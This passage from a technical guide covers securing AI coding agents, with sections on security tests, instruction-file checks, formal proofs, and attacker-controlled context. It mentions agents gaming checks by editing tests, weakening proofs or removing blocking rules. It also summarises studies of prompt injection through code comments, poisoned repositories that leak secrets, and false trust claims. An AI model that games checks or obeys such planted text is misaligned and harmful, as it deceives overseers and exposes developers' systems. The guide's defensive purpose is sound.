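The tests should also include legitimate exports that must succeed. The assumption that attackers can't change `session.customer_id` is checked by testing the login system instead. AI systems can help write the tests. *STAF* (2025), for example, generates executable security tests for cars from attack trees.

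Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, studied how much security tests help a model while it writes code. They used 31 small Python tasks from three benchmarks and five models, the largest being DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each task had visible tests and hidden tests, which covered different kinds of behaviour or attack. Including the visible tests in the request raised the share of programs that passed all the hidden ones by an average of 19.3 percentage points. The share rose in seven of the nine combinations of benchmark and model and fell in two. With so few tasks, none of the comparisons was statistically significant after correction.

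The researchers also ran 465 first drafts and let the model revise those that failed a visible test, up to twice. In the version that reported security failures first, the model revised 252 drafts. After revision, 80 programs that had failed the hidden tests passed them, and none that had passed began to fail. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because each revision started from the same draft.

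But passing the visible tests did not guarantee security. Depending on the method, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed them failed a hidden test. One program that checked web addresses passed every visible test but failed when the hidden tests disguised an address in ways the visible tests had not. More rounds of revision don't help in such cases, because the visible tests give the model no failure to fix.

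An agent might also edit the tests or write code that recognises their exact inputs, so a team should keep some tests where the agent can't read or change them. Liang and colleagues accepted tests for two of the benchmarks only if a secure program passed them and a vulnerable but working version failed at least one. A team can check its own tests the same way, by deleting the ownership check and confirming that a test fails.

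### Compiling an instruction file into checks

Writing these checks by hand takes time. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that generates checks from a project's agent instruction file:

1. The system splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under "Backend" therefore doesn't apply to the whole project.
2. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense alone, then classifies it as a rule about commands, code patterns, the structure of the project, or design principles that need judgment.
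3. Claude Code writes a Python program to check each rule of the first three kinds. For design principles, it writes instructions for an AI reviewer, which can only give warnings.
4. As the coding agent works, small wrapper programs block forbidden commands, and the other checks examine its code. The agent sees which rule it broke and where, and can try again.

Sharma tested ContextCov with GPT-5.2 on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects. The final code was free of violations in 88.3% of tasks with ContextCov, 67.0% when the agent had only the instruction file, and 50.3% when a second AI model reviewed the code against the file. The checks did not make the agent worse at solving the tasks, since it solved 57.3% with them and 53.0% without. They increased the average time per task from 328 seconds to 422.

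The 88.3% probably overstates how well the agent followed the developers' rules, because the same checks supplied the feedback and scored the result. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had found in the projects' existing code and judged about 83% to be real, so some of the agent's corrections may have changed code that broke no rule. An AI system wrote the instruction files from the projects' documentation and settings. The rules covered style, tools and structure rather than security.

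The same approach could enforce some security rules. "Only the `access` module may import the database library" is a rule about structure, and it would stop an agent from querying the orders table without an `AuthorizedCustomer`. An assumption such as "Our customers are rivals" can't become a check until somebody works out what the code must do about it.

ContextCov is meant for well-meaning agents that make mistakes, and Sharma distinguishes it from a security sandbox. An agent could get around a wrapper by calling the real program by its full path. Sharma also suggests that an agent could propose a correction when a rule seems too broad. A person should approve such changes, or the agent could remove the rule that blocked it.

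### Noninterference

Some rules cover everything an attacker could learn, which no finite set of tests can fully check. Noninterference is a formal property of this kind. It means that runs that agree on public inputs also agree on public outputs. Let x and x′ be two complete inputs to a program p, including the contents of its database, and let =_L mean "looks the same to the observer". Then

$$\forall x, x':\quad x =_L x' \implies p(x) =_L p(x')$$

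For the export service, the observer is a customer, who is allowed to know their own request and orders. Everything about other customers is secret. The property therefore requires that the customer get the same reply whether or not a rival has an account, which rules out the leak that basic taint checking misses. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) gives a version for systems that keep running, in which the observer must see the same outputs at every step.

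A proof of noninterference depends partly on what its attacker model allows the observer to know. Every employee at the small firm may know about every order, but most orders at the bank are secret from any given account manager, so the same program could satisfy noninterference at the firm and violate it at the bank.

The proof also depends on the choice of what the observer can see. If p(x) includes only the text of the reply, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who measures how long the reply takes. The service might send identical text but respond more slowly when the rival exists. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small language for programming AI agents, has a machine-checked proof of "termination-insensitive" noninterference, which ignores what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

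Noninterference can also be too strict. A page that tells customers whether they order more than average would violate it, because the average depends on other customers' orders. To allow the page, the team would also have to decide what customers may learn about one another's orders and specify that as an exception.

### Proofs and specifications written by AI

AI systems can now write many of the proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and had them write code with a machine-checkable proof that it meets them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (for Rust) and 27% in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that on an easier test, where models only fill in missing proof steps in Dafny programs, the best model's success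 rate was about 89%, up from 68% in the original study. Newer models probably do better.

The specifications in these tests came with the tasks, so the models did not have to decide what the code should guarantee. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) had models write specifications for existing functions. Only 31.4% of the results passed verification, although 92% of the conditions the models wrote preserved the intended behaviour. A failed proof is visible, but *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a specification can be too permissive and still pass. For example, the original `export_report` would satisfy "The function returns a report" even when it returns a rival's orders. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) therefore scores whether a model's specification covers the requirement as well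 as whether its code meets the specification.

Access policies are security specifications that a program can enforce directly. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, a single prompt produced correct rules for 37.5% of the policies that should deny access. Splitting the work into steps and checking the results raised the share to 87.5%. Those percentages could come from as few as eight such policies.

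*Reparo* tested models on 228 repositories that use one of three policy languages. After repairs, the official validators accepted at least 99% of the generated policies in every language, although they rejected 41–56% of the developers' own. The validators check only whether a policy is well formed. On test requests from a second model, the policies made the expected decision at least 98% of the time in one language but only 76–80% in another, though some of the tests were wrong. On 12 of the repositories, agreement was 91.9% when the model could use code, comments and documentation, but 63.8% with code alone. Writing and testing a policy took about five minutes and cost between $0.55 and $1.57 per repository.

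An agent can also make a proof succeed by changing the property or adding a convenient assumption. *SLED-IFV* (2026) guards against this when it checks hardware designs for information leaks. A language model suggests ways to simplify the proof, but the surrounding software stops it from altering the property or adding assumptions, and a solver must still prove the original property. A bad suggestion can therefore waste time but can't produce a false proof. On one multiplier circuit, a suggestion cut the solver's time from 39 seconds to under one second. The researchers also run the method on deliberately leaky designs to confirm that it finds the leaks. A software team could apply the same safeguards by keeping the specification in a file that the agent can't edit and confirming that the proof fails when the ownership check is removed.

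## What if an attacker writes the context?

A team can stop a coding agent from editing the specification, but the agent also reads text that other people wrote. According to the export service's threat model, the gateway checks only whether the caller has logged in. Suppose an attacker changes that line to "the gateway checks that the caller owns the orders". An agent that believes the new line has a good reason to leave the ownership check out of `export_report`. The documents and comments that contain a project's security assumptions are also inputs to the agent, so they need their own trust boundary.

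### The developer's text and everyone else's

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, divide the text a coding assistant receives into two parts. D is what the developer wrote, including the request and the developer's own code. U is everything from elsewhere, such as pasted snippets, library code and the output of other tools. The trust boundary lies between them, and text crosses it whenever the assistant adds outside material to the model's input. An assistant that respected the boundary would follow instructions in D and treat U only as material to reason about. But the model produces a program y by sampling from

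$$P(y \mid D \cup U)$$

which doesn't depend on who wrote which part.

As a partial substitute, model developers train models to prioritize messages from the agent's maker and the user over text that a tool returns, such as the contents of a file. This helps when a comment contradicts the user's request. But when no instruction covers the matter, agents act on tool output, as Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*.

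The agent's own software can also put text from other sources into user messages. Claude Code puts a project's CLAUDE.md into a user message, with a note that the model must follow it exactly, so anyone who can edit that file has much of the user's authority over the model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of what coding agents send to their models, found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text in messages labelled as the user's. The user's actual prompt made up less than 0.1% of each request the study examined.

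Better labels would solve only part of the problem. A rule to treat outside text as data would stop an agent from obeying "leave out the ownership check". But an attacker could instead write a false statement of fact, such as "the gateway checks ownership", and a threat model consists largely of facts that the agent is supposed to use.

### Insecure instructions in comments

Munir and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model completed 700 small web request handlers in which a comment asked for something insecure, and 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless instructions. Automated detectors found a weakness of at least medium severity in 77.4–92.3% of the handlers, depending on the model, and in 1.7–5.1% of the ordinary programs. Models trained to follow instructions did about as badly on the handlers (84.5% on average) as models without that training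 (86.5%), and larger models were not clearly safer.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the comments because every web handler passed user input to a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a vulnerability. The prompt also told the models to complete the parts that the comments marked, so following the comments was the assigned task. The results are good evidence that these models usually follow insecure instructions, but weaker evidence of how often a planted comment would override a developer's request for something else.

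None of the ten models is close to the current frontier. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite a 100-sample benchmark in which adversarial comments had no significant effect on how frontier models reviewed code. The memory files that discouraged defensive checks, discussed earlier, also had no clear effect. However, *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) found that insecure entries in an assistant's memory raised average vulnerability rates by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. A specific preference, such as one for an outdated hash function, may be more dangerous than general advice because the model can apply it directly.

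Checking the code afterwards helps only partly. The best single detector that Munir and colleagues tried, a small AI judge, missed about a third of the vulnerable programs, and three detectors together still missed more than a fifth.

### Poisoned repositories

An attacker who can alter a repository may get an agent to run malicious code on the developer's machine. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's ordinary choices affect this risk. In 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4 on altered copies of 20 open-source repositories, they varied the task, the phrasing of the request and the guidance the agent received. They counted an attack as successful if a secret they had planted reached a server they controlled.

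| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The researchers altered a configuration file for the set-up task and a test file for the other three. The agent often examined configuration files critically during set-up but treated test files as something to run, so the difference between the first two rows may come partly from the type of file. That can't explain why running the tests was so much riskier than fixing a bug, because both tasks used an altered test file.

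The phrasing of the request mattered less. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with a plain request, 26.5% with a vague one full of typing errors, 21.1% with a chatty one and 20.5% with a terse one. Only the terse request differed significantly from the plain one. Zhu and colleagues offer two conflicting explanations. One is that the agent explored more and so discovered the altered files, and the other is that it did less and stopped before running them. The second fits their data better. Terse requests also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, from 62.3% to 54.7%, and the share it completed without a successful attack hardly changed, so writing shorter requests is not much of a defence.

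Security rules made the agent more likely to warn the user but not clearly safer. When Zhu and colleagues added security rules to the agent's ordinary guidance, warnings rose from 10.1% to 14.8% of runs. Attacks succeeded in 22.3% of runs with the rules, 25.5% with the ordinary guidance alone and 22.6% with no guidance. Some warnings came after the malicious code had run, so the researchers recommend that the surrounding software block execution as soon as the agent raises an alert.

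The software around the model also seems to affect how often attacks succeed. Without extra guidance, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 22.6% of runs in Codex and 7.7% in another agent, OpenCode. But OpenCode also completed fewer tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

### False statements of trust

A false sentence in a threat model can cause harm without telling the agent to do anything. If it describes an input as trusted, an agent writing new code may omit a check, and a scanner may dismiss a real vulnerability.

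Liu and Gao measured how models reviewing code respond to false reassurance. In 16,572 audits, they asked eleven model configurations whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable, and added notes like those from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely claimed that a vulnerable function contained the missing check, or that a repaired function still lacked it. As a baseline, the models reviewed the same functions with accurate notes.

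False assurances lowered the detection rates of GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 by 19 percentage points each, the largest drops among the eleven. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and for two configurations they raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. One DeepSeek model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers had it verify each claim separately, it refuted about three-quarters of each kind, so it could usually have caught the false assurances if it had checked them.

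These claims were about checks inside the function, which the model could read. A claim about the gateway is harder for the model to dispute because the gateway's settings are in another repository. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI security agents, found that the most effective false claims were often about external dependencies and runtime behaviour, which an agent can't easily verify.

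*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) reviews 12 AI-based vulnerability scanners. One of them, RepoAudit, dropped a real vulnerability in one of three runs after reading a planted comment that claimed the code was safe. Evron also warns that a scanner may accept documentation as proof that the running system enforces a control, but did not trace this problem to a particular product. To prevent such mistakes, Codex Security has a rule that it may dismiss a finding only on evidence from the source code. The rule works for a claim like "this value has been validated", but it can't work for "we trust the server's administrators" because no code confirms whom the owner trusts.

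### Outdated statements need no attacker

Suppose the report service's instruction file still contains the line "only staff can reach this service", which was true when somebody wrote it. Now that customers use the service, the line can mislead an agent just as well as one planted by an attacker. Such outdated lines are probably common. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed after the first version.

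Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one coding convention and the existing code consistently used another. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. This fits with models learning to prioritize instructions over tool output, since the file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output.

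One sentence in the user's own instruction file, which gave existing code precedence over documentation, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. That sentence could do harm when applied to security rules. If the threat model requires an ownership check and an old function lacks it, an agent that follows the code will leave out the check too. It would be safer to tell the agent to follow whichever is stricter, the code or the documentation, and report the conflict. Xu and Wu tested conventions such as how to print messages, so the effect of either instruction on security is unknown.

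Agents are also unlikely to correct the file themselves. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from real repositories in 732 runs with two models. The agents worked around wrong paths and fixed nearly every bug, but never repaired the outdated line. One line gave a test command for a folder that had moved. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with that line, the model's first check of its fix ran no tests, and the call often looked successful. Unlike a wrong path, which eventually produces an error message, an outdated statement about what to trust produces none, and ordinary functional tests will pass without the security check it led the agent to omit.

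### Protecting the documents

The simplest defence is to review changes to these files as carefully as changes to code. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that projects often merge documentation-only changes automatically. A team can instead require approval from someone who knows the system whenever a change touches the threat model or an instruction file. But a reviewer sees only what has changed. The line about staff became false because the company opened the service to customers, which may not have changed any file in the repository. The team should also reread the threat model whenever it gives new people access.

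Records of who wrote what help separate the team's statements from everyone else's. A project's change history shows which account added each line, and provenance tags can mark which claims a maintainer has confirmed. The agent's software could load the threat model only from the approved branch and treat every other file as outside text. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account would still get past these checks, and a genuine maintainer can be wrong.

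Showing the author's name to the model may even backfire. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code with different descriptions of who wrote it, such as a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. The descriptions shifted verdicts by an average of 18.4% on the researchers' measure. Including an earlier verdict in the prompt shifted them by 23.5%, and the framing of the task shifted them by 33.2%. Ordinary software should therefore use authorship to decide which files count as instructions, without presenting it to the model as a sign of quality.

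A third defence is a standing policy, kept outside the repository, that project text may add to but not weaken. If the project's files describe further attackers, the agent must defend against those as well as the ones in the policy. A planted sentence can then add needless checks but can't remove any that the policy requires. The drawback is that the agent also ignores genuine exclusions in the project's files, such as "only the owner runs this tool", so a person has to add them to the standing policy.

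If the policy is only more text in the prompt, the model may not follow it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that even instructions in the same category differ sharply in whether anyone can verify that an agent followed them. A rule in the database is stronger because it withholds a rival's orders regardless of what is written in a comment.

Finally, a team can check claims of trust independently. Liu and Gao used a separate model call to compare each claim with the code, then showed the reviewing model which claims the code contradicted. One model's detection of vulnerabilities under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% on functions it had not seen before. A second model gained six percentage points, which could be chance. The method also doubles the number of model calls. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify in the review prompt was less reliable, raising detection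 from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions but only from 38% to 45% on a new set.

What counts as an independent check depends on the claim:

| Claim about the export service | How to check it |
|---|---|
| `export_report` compares `customer_id` with the session | Read the code |
| The gateway checks ownership | Read the gateway's settings, or test the running service |
| Only staff can reach the service | Try to reach it from outside the company |
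| Support staff may see every customer's orders | Ask the owner |

The team can check the claim about the gateway by running its existing test for rivals' orders against the deployed system. It has to repeat the test whenever the gateway's settings change, because those changes won't appear in the service's own repository.
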